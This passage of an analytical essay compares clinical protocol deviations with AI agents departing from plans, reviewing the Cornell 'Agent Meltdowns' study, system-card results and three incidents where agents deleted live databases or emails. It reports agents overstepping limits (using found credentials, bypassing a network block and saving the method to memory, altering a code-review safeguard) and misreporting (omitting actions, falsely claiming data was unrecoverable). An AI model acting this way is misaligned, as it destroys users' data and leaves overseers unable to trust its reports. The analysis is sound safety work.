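In clinical practice, it is harder to tell which departures from protocol were good ones. Kahol, Vankipuram and colleagues tried to find out in *Deviations from protocol in a complex trauma environment* (2011) by watching trauma teams at a hospital in Phoenix, Arizona. *Understanding Adaptive Behaviors in Complex Clinical Environments* (Vankipuram, 2012) describes that study more fully and extends it.

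One researcher watched ten cases over three months and noted what each team member did. Two of the patients were in critical condition and eight were less severely ill. The researcher and an experienced trauma surgeon then compared the notes with Advanced Trauma Life Support, a standard procedure for assessing and treating injured patients. They classified each departure as an error, which could harm the patient's outcome; an innovation, which could improve it; a proactive deviation, which prepared for a future need; or a reactive deviation, which responded to a change in the patient.

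| Average number per case | Critical patients | Less critical patients |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Innovations | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Proactive deviations | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Reactive deviations | 11.5 | 4.1 |

About 26% of the deviations were errors. The teams deviated more often with the critical patients, about 14 times per case compared with about 8 for the others, but made fewer errors per case. There were only two critical patients, so the difference in errors could easily be chance. The example still shows why a raw count of deviations is a poor measure of care, because it would rate the care of the critical patients as worse even though the teams made fewer errors with them.

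First- and second-year residents made the most errors. The senior surgeons' record is less clear. Vankipuram reports that they made no errors in the ten cases, but the published abstract describes experts' deviations as a combination of errors and innovations.

Vankipuram then added 20 cases, for a total of 30, half led by junior residents and half by senior residents. The analysis covered 161 deviations, an average of 5.4 per case, and used revised definitions. A deviation now counted as an error if it broke the prescribed order in a way that disrupted the work, compromised the patient's care, or forced somebody to repeat a task. In one error, a junior resident tried to remove a patient's spine board before anyone had confirmed that the spine was uninjured. An innovation had to bring something new and potentially beneficial. One resident, for instance, spent less than 15 seconds examining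 an injured leg and ordered an x-ray of it along with the standard ones, so the results came back sooner.

Teams under junior and senior leaders did not differ significantly in how often they deviated, but senior residents' cases had more innovations and proactive steps, and junior residents' cases had more errors. Junior residents themselves made 64% of the errors and 7% of the innovations, while attending surgeons (the fully qualified specialists) made 44% of the innovations. These percentages don't show how often each group erred or innovated relative to its opportunities, because nobody counted how many decisions each person made. Junior residents may have carried out more of the tasks on which errors were possible.

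Errors happened at every stage, but innovations appeared only after the primary survey, the first rapid check for injuries that could kill the patient within minutes. Vankipuram suggests that the early steps leave little room to adapt, while later steps leave more.

The categories are uncertain. Two raters experienced in observing clinicians independently sorted 38 of the deviations, and their agreement on these four categories was substantial. But they disagreed about a surgeon who learned that a patient might have tuberculosis and asked a nurse whether there was a protocol for it. One rater called the question an innovation, the other called it reactive, and the original analysis had classified it as proactive. The definitions also depend partly on actual or possible outcomes. The notes included each person's role, so a rater who expects surgeons to know what they are doing may be more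 likely to classify a surgeon's unusual action as an innovation.

### Departures from guidelines and deaths

Pierson's *Failure to Adhere to Evidence-Based Guidelines Worsens Outcomes* reports a much larger study, by Todd Rice and colleagues, of survival among 556 severely injured patients in an international trial of a clotting drug. The drug had not reduced deaths, so the researchers pooled both arms. All the patients were supposed to be treated under the same guidelines for damage control, transfusing blood and running the ventilator. Senior clinicians at a coordinating centre reviewed each patient's first five days almost as they happened and graded how closely the hospital had followed the guidelines.

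| Departure from the guidelines | Share of patients | Deaths within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None or minor | 53% | 10% |
| Moderate | 37% | 9% |
| Major | 10% | 29% |

Pierson finds it "pretty convincing" that rigid adherence to the best current evidence saves lives. The results give reason to worry about repeated, systematic departures. The evidence on moderate departures is less clear, since they came with more organ failure and more days on the ventilator but no more deaths. The results also don't directly show whether justified departures are harmful, because the reviewers graded the size of each departure and not the reason for it. A surgeon who repeatedly broke the transfusion rule because a patient was bleeding to death could be in the same group as one who broke it without ever having read it.

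Confounding could explain part of the difference in deaths. A confounder is something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, and here the obvious candidate is how sick the patient was. Suppose a hospital treats 200 very sick patients, of whom 30% will die, and 200 milder cases, of whom 5% will die. Suppose also that departing from the guideline makes no difference to anyone's survival, but that doctors depart from it for 60% of the very sick patients and 10% of the milder ones:

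| | Very sick | Milder | Total | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors departed from the guideline | 120 patients, 36 deaths | 20 patients, 1 death | 140 patients, 37 deaths | 26% |
| Doctors followed the guideline | 80 patients, 24 deaths | 180 patients, 9 deaths | 260 patients, 33 deaths | 13% |

The death rate is twice as high among patients whose doctors departed from the guideline, even though the departures did nothing. The Phoenix teams deviated almost twice as often with critical patients, which suggests that this concern is realistic. Pierson points out that the trial's carefully selected patients were relatively alike. That reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because patients who were alike at the start may have differed a great deal by the third day, when a doctor was deciding whether to break a rule.

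To find out whether justified departures help, researchers would have to sort departures by the reason for them, without knowing the patients' outcomes, and then compare patients who were equally sick when the decision was made. The Phoenix study assessed whether departures were justified but did not compare survival. Rice and colleagues did compare survival, but without separating justified departures from the rest.

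Even careful clinicians depart from protocols for different reasons. *Reality rarely looks like the guidelines*, a study of hospital physicians' experiences treating war wounds, finds that some could not follow protocols because they lacked space or materials. Others chose not to, for medical reasons or to keep a good relationship with the patient. Some of the departures could have led to infections or antibiotic resistance. A study that counted all these departures together would mostly measure shortages.

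The case for letting skilled clinicians adapt protocols rests more on the fact that guidelines can't cover every patient than on measured benefits. There is stronger evidence that large departures are associated with bad outcomes, though it doesn't show how much of the harm the departures caused.

### Applying the exception to a software agent

The hazard exception is attractive for agents because it lets them act to prevent harm without allowing every change they consider an improvement. The shop's agent could prevent an imminent loss, but it would have to ask before reorganising the database in a way it thought better.

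The closest equivalent of a trial protocol is whatever the owner has approved, which may be much less than the whole plan. If the agent wrote the eight steps itself and the owner approved only the outcome and the limits, the agent can reorder the copying or use a different tool without asking. If the owner reviewed and approved each step, changing one is a deviation. Most owners will probably approve something in between, so it helps to write down which steps are fixed. The backup and the final check before deletion are good candidates.

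Here is how the exception would apply to three departures that the agent might consider after it finds the late orders:

| Proposed action | Urgent | Protective | No more than necessary | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the deletion | Yes, it comes soon in the plan | Yes, it saves the only copy of some orders | Yes, it only holds back a step | Pause, and report at once |
| Switch off the marketplace program | Not usually, because the colleague can answer first | Partly, but the shop may miss new orders | No, the agent can copy the late orders instead | Ask first |
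| Move to a cheaper provider | No | No | No | Ask first |

Pausing the deletion easily passes this test, and the agent should report the pause as a clinician would report a departure from protocol. It should tell the owner that the old database holds orders missing from the new one, that it has deleted nothing, and that it proposes to copy the orders and have the colleague redirect the program. It should add that late orders will keep arriving in the old database until somebody acts, so that the owner doesn't mistake the pause for a solution.

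Switching off the program is harder to rule out if the program develops a fault and starts deleting old orders faster than the agent can copy them, and neither the colleague nor the owner replies. Pausing the program would then be urgent, protective and perhaps the only thing that works. The shop's contract still forbids the agent to interfere with other people's programs. The clinical exception doesn't settle this, because it lets investigators depart from a protocol they have agreed to follow but gives them no new authority over another team's work. An owner who wants the agent to step in should authorise it beforehand, for instance by letting it pause a program that is destroying orders if nobody answers within five minutes.

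The main objection to borrowing the rule is that it was made for clinicians. Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline, investigators should have suitable education, training and experience, and a qualified physician or other qualified professional is in charge of medical decisions. The sponsor should consider removing an investigator who seriously and persistently breaks the rules, but an agent has no career to lose. The guideline's approach to delegation is more useful here, since an investigator can delegate tasks but keeps ultimate responsibility for them. Similarly, the shop's owner, or whoever runs the agent, would remain responsible for what it does, and so would need a record complete enough to check.

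Investigators can also examine the patient, while an agent sees only what its tools return. The agents that Zhu and colleagues tested usually failed to recover from wrong answers that looked normal, so an agent could easily miss a real hazard. It could also act on a false one described in a stranger's message. Allowing agents to depart from a plan whenever a hazard is "apparent" may therefore be too permissive.

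The Phoenix results weakly support this too, since less experienced doctors there made most of the errors. It would be reasonable to give a new agent very little discretion, and more as it builds up a record of good decisions on similar tasks. But a clinician's experience usually carries over from one patient to the next, whereas an agent that handles databases well may have no information about how a particular shop works.

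These objections are reasons to narrow the exception for agents rather than remove it. An agent acting without permission should only hold back a step or do something it can exactly undo. If it has misread the situation, the owner loses a little time and perhaps some rent on the old database. Clinicians sometimes have to do something irreversible in an emergency, such as an amputation, but a shop's agent will rarely need to.

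An ethics committee may need weeks to approve an amendment, but the shop's owner can often answer a message within minutes, so an agent will face far fewer hazards that are too urgent to ask about first. Five working days would be much too long to wait for the agent's report, because the agent could take thousands of further actions in that time, many of them relying on the departure. The agent should send its report before it does anything else that depends on the departure. The next section discusses whether agents can be trusted to report their own departures.

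## How blocked agents make a setback worse

The emergency exception works only if an agent takes the smallest safe step and reports it. Blocked agents often do neither and instead look for another way to finish, which can do more damage than the obstacle did.

### From a setback to compounding harm

Compounding harm is damage that grows because each response to a setback adds to it. If h₀ is the harm from the setback itself and hᵢ is the harm from the agent's i-th response, the total is

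H = h₀ + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ.

When a single mistake causes the harm, one term makes up nearly all of the total. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6, running without protection, sometimes tried to change a setting for a temporary directory and instead wiped the user's entire home directory. When harm compounds, h₀ is often close to zero, and the agent would have avoided most of the damage by stopping at the first error.

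Suppose the shop's agent tries to copy the late orders, but the old database won't let it read the marketplace table. The colleague restricted the table because it contains payment details. The harm could then grow in four steps:

1. The agent makes a wrong diagnosis. It concludes that its own account is misconfigured.
2. It widens its search for a way to finish. It reads through the colleague's files and finds a password.
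3. It acts outside its mandate. It uses the password to change who can access the table, and the marketplace program can no longer record new orders.
4. It leaves this out of its report. It tells the owner only that it has copied the late orders.

The original error delayed a few orders. Now the agent has seen payment details that it should not have read, and the shop is losing every marketplace sale. Because the report is incomplete, the owner has no reason to check the table, so the losses continue.

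### Seven ordinary errors

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues at Cornell University, 2026) measured how often agents respond unsafely to everyday errors. It defines an accidental meltdown as unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to a harmless error when nobody is attacking or misleading the agent.

The tests covered four agent systems: OpenAI Codex, Magentic-One, HAL Generalist Agent and Claw Code. Each gives a language model tools and runs the model's commands. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, three sizes of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20, though not every model ran in every system. The table shows the share of runs with at least one behaviour of medium or high severity.

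| Error | What the user asked for | Runs | Medium or high severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| File missing | A summary of the file | 180 | 80.6% |
| Script needs software that isn't installed | Run the script and say what happened | 180 | 10.6% |
| No permission to read a file | A one-line summary of the file | 180 | 80.0% |
| File protected by the administrator | One value from the file | 180 | 89.4% |
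| Web address not found | An analysis of the data there | 840 | 69.5% |
| Web page only partly retrieved | Details from the missing part | 180 | 14.4% |
| Website refusing further requests | An analysis of the data there | 180 | 91.7% |

Across all 2,000 runs, including 80 of Claude Code, a fifth system, 1,297 (65%) contained such behaviours, with an average of two per affected run. Weighting the seven errors equally would give about 62%, so the overall rate doesn't depend much on the large number of runs with a missing web address.

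The wording of the tasks may explain the two low rates. If a user asks whether a script ran, "no" is a useful answer, and an agent with part of a web page can summarise that part. In the other five tasks, an honest agent might have nothing to deliver except bad news. If this explanation is right, users could prevent some overreach by saying in advance that an accurate report of failure is an acceptable result.

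The same agents rarely misbehaved when nothing went wrong. In 406 successful runs without an error, the researchers found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity. The rate of harmful steps was 0.4 per 1,000, compared with 67 per 1,000 in the runs with errors. The comparison excludes error-free runs that failed, in which agents may have overreached for other reasons.

One of the researchers' trial runs shows how a small error can escalate. They asked an agent using GPT-5.2 to read a text file on a researcher's website, but the file didn't exist. The agent widened its search until it had read every text file in the researcher's public code repositories. One of them contained a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. The agent's OpenAI account was then flagged and blocked, and university administrators and campus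 security became involved.

### What counts as a meltdown

The 65% figure counts behaviours whether or not they caused actual damage. The behaviours fall into 13 kinds, in five groups: searching beyond the task, misleading reports, contacting outsiders without authorisation, weakening security boundaries, and accessing or disclosing private information. A behaviour could count as medium severity even if the agent only planned it or something blocked it. Giving the user specific instructions for loosening a file's permissions could also count, even though the user could choose not to follow them. Contacting outsiders was the most common kind with GPT-5, but the email tool was simulated, so nobody received the messages.

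The language model GPT-5.4 mini graded the runs. Experts agreed with it on the kind of behaviour in 96.5% of a sample of 260, and on severity in 89.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded 150 of the runs marked as meltdowns and agreed on 82% of them. If it rejected the same share of all such runs, the overall rate would fall from 65% to about 53%, not counting any meltdowns the first grader missed.

Jha and colleagues call their results a lower bound because they tested only a fixed set of single errors. That is reasonable for the range of possible behaviours, since a wider set of errors would probably reveal more of them. But it doesn't apply to how often these behaviours occur in everyday use, because many real tasks involve no such error.

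### What the agents left out of their reports

The agents told the user about only 51% of the medium- and high-severity behaviours. Their final reports omitted 41% of the behaviours they carried out successfully, so failed or abandoned attempts don't explain the low disclosure rate.

Some of these omissions may be due to brevity, since several prompts asked for "two sentences tops" or said that one line was fine. A user who wants a one-line answer still needs to know if the agent used an administrator's rights to get it, but a model could leave that out without any tendency to hide things.

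The reporting rate is also a poor measure of accuracy. With GPT-5, Codex reported 86% of its behaviours, the highest rate of the four systems, but made 94 of the 110 false or unsupported claims. False claims usually appear in the final answer, so the grader may have counted some of them as reported.

Larger models didn't report more of their behaviours. The smallest GPT-5.4 model reported 47% of its successful behaviours, the middle one 38% and the largest 44%. Claude Opus 4.8 did better in the small Claude Code test, where it left out 32% of its medium- and high-severity behaviours, a figure that also counts unsuccessful ones.

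In one run of that test, the agent found that the network was blocking a website, so it stopped and noted the block in its memory for future sessions. The researchers had switched on a mode that keeps an agent working until it reaches its goal, so the software prompted it to continue. The agent then found a way around the block, saved the method to its memory and kept looking for a dataset that had never existed. Its final answer mentioned the workaround but not the saved instructions. A later agent could follow those instructions without knowing that anyone had meant to block the site, though the researchers didn't test whether one would.

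An owner therefore can't rely on the agent to report when it departs from the plan. The surrounding software should keep a separate record of every action, as some of the recovery systems already do.

### Capability, effort and persistence

Five of the 13 kinds of behaviour became more common with each newer model from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and with each increase in size within the GPT-5.4 family. These included searching the user's files, searching the web and getting around limits on access. Larger and newer models also tended to show several kinds of behaviour in the same run. A model that is better at finding solutions will also find more unauthorised ones. But the researchers had fewer runs for models other than GPT-5, and the trend comes from one company's models.

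More reasoning didn't make the agents more careful. Meltdowns occurred at every effort level tested with GPT-5, and a few kinds generally became more common as effort rose. Higher effort did greatly improve GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed tasks in AGNI. More reasoning seems to help a model get past an obstacle without making it much more likely to check whether it should get past it.

Telling an agent to persist may also increase the harm. In 40 ordinary runs of the Claude Code test, Opus 4.8 showed 39 medium- or high-severity behaviours and carried out 26 of them successfully. In 40 runs with the persistent mode, it showed 52 and carried out 35 successfully.

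A limit on the number of steps might seem an easy remedy, because runs with errors took two to three times as many steps as runs without them, and runs with meltdowns were longer still. The researchers calculated what various limits would have done:

| Limit | Meltdowns prevented | Successful error-free runs cut short |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 69.8% | 49.8% |
| 5 steps | 50.1% | 35.5% |
| 10 steps | 20.0% | 10.6% |
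| 20 steps | 5.3% | 4.4% |

A step limit low enough to prevent half the meltdowns would also have interrupted more than a third of the successful runs. Those tasks were short, but a database migration might need hundreds of steps. A step limit could also stop the agent after it redirects the shop's customers but before it rescues the late orders. A better approach would be to limit particular kinds of action after an error, for instance by requiring approval before the agent uses a new credential.

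### Why success depends on the mandate

AGNI and the Cornell study by Jha and colleagues can score the same action in opposite ways. If an agent restores its own write access to a directory and passes the grader's test, AGNI counts that as adapting. The Cornell study counts changing permissions on a protected resource as weakening a security boundary, with high severity if the change succeeds. Whether restoring access was acceptable depends on who had restricted the directory and why.

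What a blocked agent may do depends on its mandate, which can be clearly implied as well as stated. Someone who asks for a summary of a file implies that the agent may open it, and probably that it may look in the next folder if the name is misspelled. The request doesn't imply that the agent may search a colleague's email for a copy.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, gives a test for the unstated part. It classes behaviour as severe if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object. By that test, the shop's agent may retry a failed copy, but it may not use the colleague's password.

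A blocked agent may be able to get around a restriction without being authorised to do so. In one of the Cornell tasks, the user wanted the headline from a file that the agent had no permission to read, but the agent could take on administrator rights without a password. Some users would be glad for the agent to use those rights, while others would have locked the file on purpose. The user didn't say whether the agent could use them, so the score partly depends on what the graders assumed.

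To score such a run fairly, the test has to state the mandate before the agent starts. There are then four possible results:

| | Every action within the mandate | Some action outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Task finished | Success | Overreach, even if nothing broke |
| Task not finished | A justified stop if no authorised route remained, otherwise a failure | Overreach without even the benefit of a result |

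AGNI's success rate combines the two results in the top row. The Cornell rate roughly corresponds to the right-hand column, whether or not the agent finished. Neither rate measures how often an agent finishes a task by authorised means alone, the figure the shop's owner would want.

Stating the limits can also change what an agent does. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra hard simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. According to the system card, when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Everything was simulated, and the model often considered that it might be, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

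In the same tests, the model often tried to ask the user before taking certain actions, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. The shop's mandate should state that an out-of-office reply is not approval.

### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's guide to how its models should behave, warns that an assistant may misunderstand a task, for example by deleting all of a user's files when asked to "clean up my desktop" (OpenAI, 2025). The assistant should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. To reduce the harm from mistakes while carrying out a task, it should control side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds.

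In a separate explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI says that an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in the details on its own while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concern other subjects, such as teenagers and false premises.

These principles would discourage the shop's agent from using the colleague's password, but they leave a lot to its judgment. For example, "where appropriate" doesn't make clear whether the agent should ask before copying a restricted table. The owner can specify this in the mandate and enforce it by giving the agent an account that cannot read the table.

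OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test that comes close to changing an agent's files while it works. OpenAI inserted a user's changes and data into the agent's working environment and measured whether the agent could complete its task without overwriting them.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
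| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If these scores are shares of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol overwrote the user's work in about 17% of them. In another 39%, it left that work alone but didn't complete the task correctly. OpenAI deliberately made the test difficult, so these rates don't reflect everyday use. It had also added cautious prompts to earlier models, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting work without needing such prompts. According to the same card, GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

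GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's other tests:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for another way after a warning or refusal | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around a block by an automated safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Destructive action in a simulated workplace | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Any misaligned outcome in the simulated workplace | 18.8% | 3.4% |
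| Any misaligned outcome, with rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |

(The first two rows are for maximum reasoning effort. The misaligned outcomes include unauthorised purchases, leaked data and unauthorised messages as well as destructive actions.)

The first row is closest to the Cornell study because it measures what an agent does after meeting a barrier. Astra is the more capable model but persisted far less often, so overreach doesn't have to grow with capability. OpenAI penalises unauthorised actions in training, which probably explains part of the improvement. Astra still looked for a way past the barrier in nearly a fifth of these mostly low-stakes tests.

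A model with a 0.0% rate of destructive actions may still take them. OpenAI also had both models take the next turn in 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools, and used a monitor to flag severe misbehaviour. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. In one of Astra's cases, the user asked for an urgent release, and the model altered a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code into the live system. In another, it took a secret key from a running service without asking.

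Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. This awareness may make a model behave better than it would in real work. But among tasks where neither model's reasoning showed it, Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions. It rates Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, the model in the Cornell team's Claude Code test. Anthropic and OpenAI use different tests, so their results don't show whose models are safer.

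### Three deletions

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company that hosts software and provides tools for writing it. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says that he had worked with the agent for nine days on the app, which was for a database of business contacts. He then told the agent to freeze the code. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that the agent deleted the live database during the freeze.

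We don't know what the agent believed at that moment. It later wrote that it had "panicked", but it gave that explanation when questioned, and it is not a record of its reasoning. The database was in use and the freeze was in force. Lemkin had changed his instructions by ordering the freeze, but nothing suggests that a change in the world caused the deletion, so this looks like an error by the agent.

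According to SFist (2025), Lemkin said that the agent also fabricated reports and user data, and told him that recovery was impossible. But The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes, and Replit did recover the data. If Lemkin had believed the false report and stopped looking for a fix, the loss could have become permanent. Of the three incidents, this is the clearest case of a report adding to the harm.

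The second incident, in February 2026, involved Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, and an agent called OpenClaw. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox. She couldn't stop it using her phone and had to run to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that it stopped only when she shut down all its processes.

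Yue thought the larger inbox had filled the agent's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. The software then made room by shortening the earlier conversation, a process called compaction. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), this removed her instruction to wait. If so, the agent probably acted as though it was free to delete, even though the instruction still applied and nothing relevant in the world had changed.

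Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and wondered whether she had missed one. The accounts also differ on the damage, and the Incident Database reports only that the agent tried to delete emails. It is unclear whether any were permanently lost, since many email services keep deleted messages for a while. Each deletion added to the damage, but this was not compounding harm in the strict sense, because no setback had prompted the deletions. A limit kept outside the conversation, such as an account that could read emails but not delete them, would have stayed in force after the compaction.

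The third incident did begin with a setback. In April 2026, a coding agent running in Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work for PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses. It was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent hit a login mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for a credential that would let it do this, found one in an unrelated file, and deleted the live database with a single command that took nine seconds.

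When Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. The volume held live data. The credential had been created to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account. All this was true before the agent started, so the agent's error caused the deletion, not a change in the world. A commit check on whether any live service used the volume could have prevented the deletion.

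PocketOS would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion if it had been made through Railway's website. But the agent used a different route, which took effect immediately and had no undo option. Crane believed that the volume's backups were gone too, and restored a three-month-old copy. When people arrived to collect cars, his customers had to serve them without any record of their bookings.

Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the backups had only appeared to be unavailable and that Railway recovered all the data. The recovery could not undo Saturday's disruption at the rental companies. Abdelwahab and Tom's Hardware both report that Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the route the agent used.

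The agent misjudged the problem, searched more widely for a way to fix it, and acted outside its mandate. But nearly all the harm came from one command, and when Crane asked, the agent described what it had done. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and sometimes makes things worse. This pattern fits the Cornell runs better than this incident.

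### What case reports cannot show

These incidents show that agents have damaged live systems while holding a false belief or a faulty record of their instructions. None had the same cause as the shop's late orders, where another program changed the data after the agent had checked it, so they provide no direct evidence of how often a change in the world leads to such damage.

Case reports can't provide a rate either, because people post about a deleted database but not about the thousands of tasks in which an agent asked first. OpenAI's figure of 34 flags in 54,218 simulated tasks is less vivid, but it includes the total number of tasks.

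Establishing a cause from one run is also hard. Compaction may explain the deleted emails, but nobody reran the task on the same inbox with the instruction preserved. The agents' explanations don't establish the cause either, since a model can write a plausible confession that doesn't describe what produced the action. Crane treated his agent's list of broken rules as proof of how it had failed. The list is good evidence that the agent could state the rules afterwards, but weaker evidence that it considered them when it issued the command.

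Early reports can also misstate the damage. Lemkin's agent told him that recovery was impossible, and Crane posted before Railway had recovered his data. Crane and Railway also had a stake in who was blamed, since Crane had called in lawyers and Railway was defending its product. To work out what an agent knew and which of its actions caused the damage, investigators would need a timed log of its commands, the instructions in its context when it ran each one, and the provider's record of the data later restored.

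## Stopping partway without leaving damage behind

An agent that stops at the first obstacle causes no further harm itself, but the setback may get worse without it, as it would if the shop's agent simply stopped after step five.

### Five ways to stop

"Stop" can mean any of five responses, which leave different amounts of work and risk to other people.

| Response | What the agent does | In the shop |
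|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds back the next step and keeps the task | Waits a day before deleting the old database |
| Ask | Puts a question to someone whose answer decides the next step | Asks the colleague whether the marketplace program can use the new database |
| Retreat to a safe stopping point | Takes whatever steps will bring the task to a state it can leave | Rescues the late orders, then stops |
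| Hand over | Passes the unfinished task to a person who accepts it | Gives the owner the remaining steps |
| Give up the goal | Ends the attempt | Moves the shop back to the old database |

A safe stopping point is a state in which the agent can leave a task unfinished without further damage. To reach one, the agent may need to return to an earlier state or carry out more of the plan.

Handing over the task and giving up the goal are both forms of abandonment, but after a handover somebody else still pursues the goal. An agent can also combine responses: the shop's agent could ask the colleague about the program and rescue the orders that have already arrived while it waits for an answer.

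### The argument for stopping when in doubt

"When in doubt, stop" is common advice, and it rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The agent has a serious doubt about whether its next action will do harm.
2. Stopping does no harm.
3. While the agent waits, somebody can settle the doubt.
4. An agent should prefer a harmless option to one that may do harm.

The first premise needs a threshold, since an agent can doubt almost any action. It also depends on the agent having doubts at the right times. The models that Zheng and colleagues tested reported about the same confidence in unsafe actions as in safe ones, so an agent that stops only when it feels unsure will miss many unsafe actions.

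The third premise fails if nobody knows the agent has stopped or if the only person who could help is asleep. The fourth premise is reasonable as long as little is lost by waiting, which depends on the second premise.

Stopping partway through an operation can leave the patient in a dangerous state. Surgeons sometimes leave a patient's abdomen open between operations, and *Early application of abdominal re-approximation anchor system* lists the complications such patients have historically faced, including failure of several organs (30–40%) and abnormal openings from the bowel to the skin (2–25%). The open abdomen did not cause all of this harm, since these patients were already critically ill. Other medical tasks allow even less time. If a doctor can't get air into a patient's lungs, breathing can stop and brain damage can follow within minutes, according to *Difficult Airway Management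 in the Intensive Care Unit*.

A half-moved database is less dramatic, but the premise is false there too. Once stopping has a cost, the agent has to compare it with the cost of going on. Let p be the chance that the next action does harm, L the size of that harm, r the damage per hour while the task is stopped, and t the hours until somebody answers. Stopping is then better than acting if

pL > rt.

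Suppose the shop's agent has a tool for copying the late orders but thinks there is a 10% chance the tool will duplicate some refunds, which would cost $2,000 to sort out. The expected cost of using the tool is $200. If each hour of waiting costs the shop $40 in missed parcels, the agent should wait if the owner will answer in two hours ($80) but not if the answer will take ten ($400), even though the risk of duplicate refunds is the same in both cases.

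The agent may also have a third option that is better than either. It could copy the late orders into a separate table for the warehouse to read, and leave the refunds alone until the owner answers.

The comparison is easy for the deletion in step seven, because delaying it costs only a little rent. "When in doubt, stop" is therefore good advice for that step, but not for the whole task. An agent should ask which steps it can safely delay and which it must still carry out to make the pause safe.

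### Where the agent can leave the task

The shop's plan has several safe stopping points, and the dangerous stretch lies between two of them.

| Last step completed | What the agent would leave | Safe to leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Back up, or create the new database | A spare file, or an empty database | Yes |
| Part of the copy | An incomplete set of orders that nobody uses | Yes, if its name shows that it is incomplete |
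| Check the counts | A complete copy that slowly goes out of date | Yes, if the agent copies again before the switch |
| Point the shop at the new database | Orders split between two databases | No, while the marketplace program runs |
| Redirect the program and rescue the late orders | Every order in the new database, and the old one idle | Yes |
| Delete the old database | An empty account that charges a fee | Yes, if every order exists elsewhere |

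After step five, the nearest safe stopping point is later in the plan, and the agent needs the colleague's help to reach it. If the colleague is away, the agent can still copy the late orders across, but the task is then safe to leave only until the next marketplace order arrives. The agent should tell the owner how long this temporary stopping point will last.

A save-point in a saga similarly marks a state that the system can return to, but that state may be a bad one to stay in for a week. A safe stopping point has to be tolerable for as long as the task might remain paused there.

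Before it leaves one safe stopping point, an agent should check that it can reach the next. For step five, it needs enough time, the necessary permissions, and a colleague who will answer questions. Switching the shop over late on a Friday would be a mistake even if every precondition of the step held, because there might be nobody available to redirect the program until Monday.

### Raising concerns before starting

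Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, applies similar reasoning to objections. Claude should ideally raise concerns before taking on a task, because an incomplete action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. The document compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation they have concerns about rather than stop partway through.

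The passage comes from a discussion of when Claude should act on its own judgment, for example after finding evidence of fraud during a task. Anthropic prefers that Claude raise concerns, seek clarification or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own initiative. Yet the surgeon comparison shows that declining to continue can be harmful in the middle of a task. These points are consistent if declining means holding back the doubtful action and leaving everything else in a safe state, but this is not explicit in the document.

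The same document describes refusal as a "null action" that never breaks Claude's absolute prohibitions, because they restrict what Claude does and don't require it to prevent anything. This applies only to those prohibitions, and Anthropic warns elsewhere that Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

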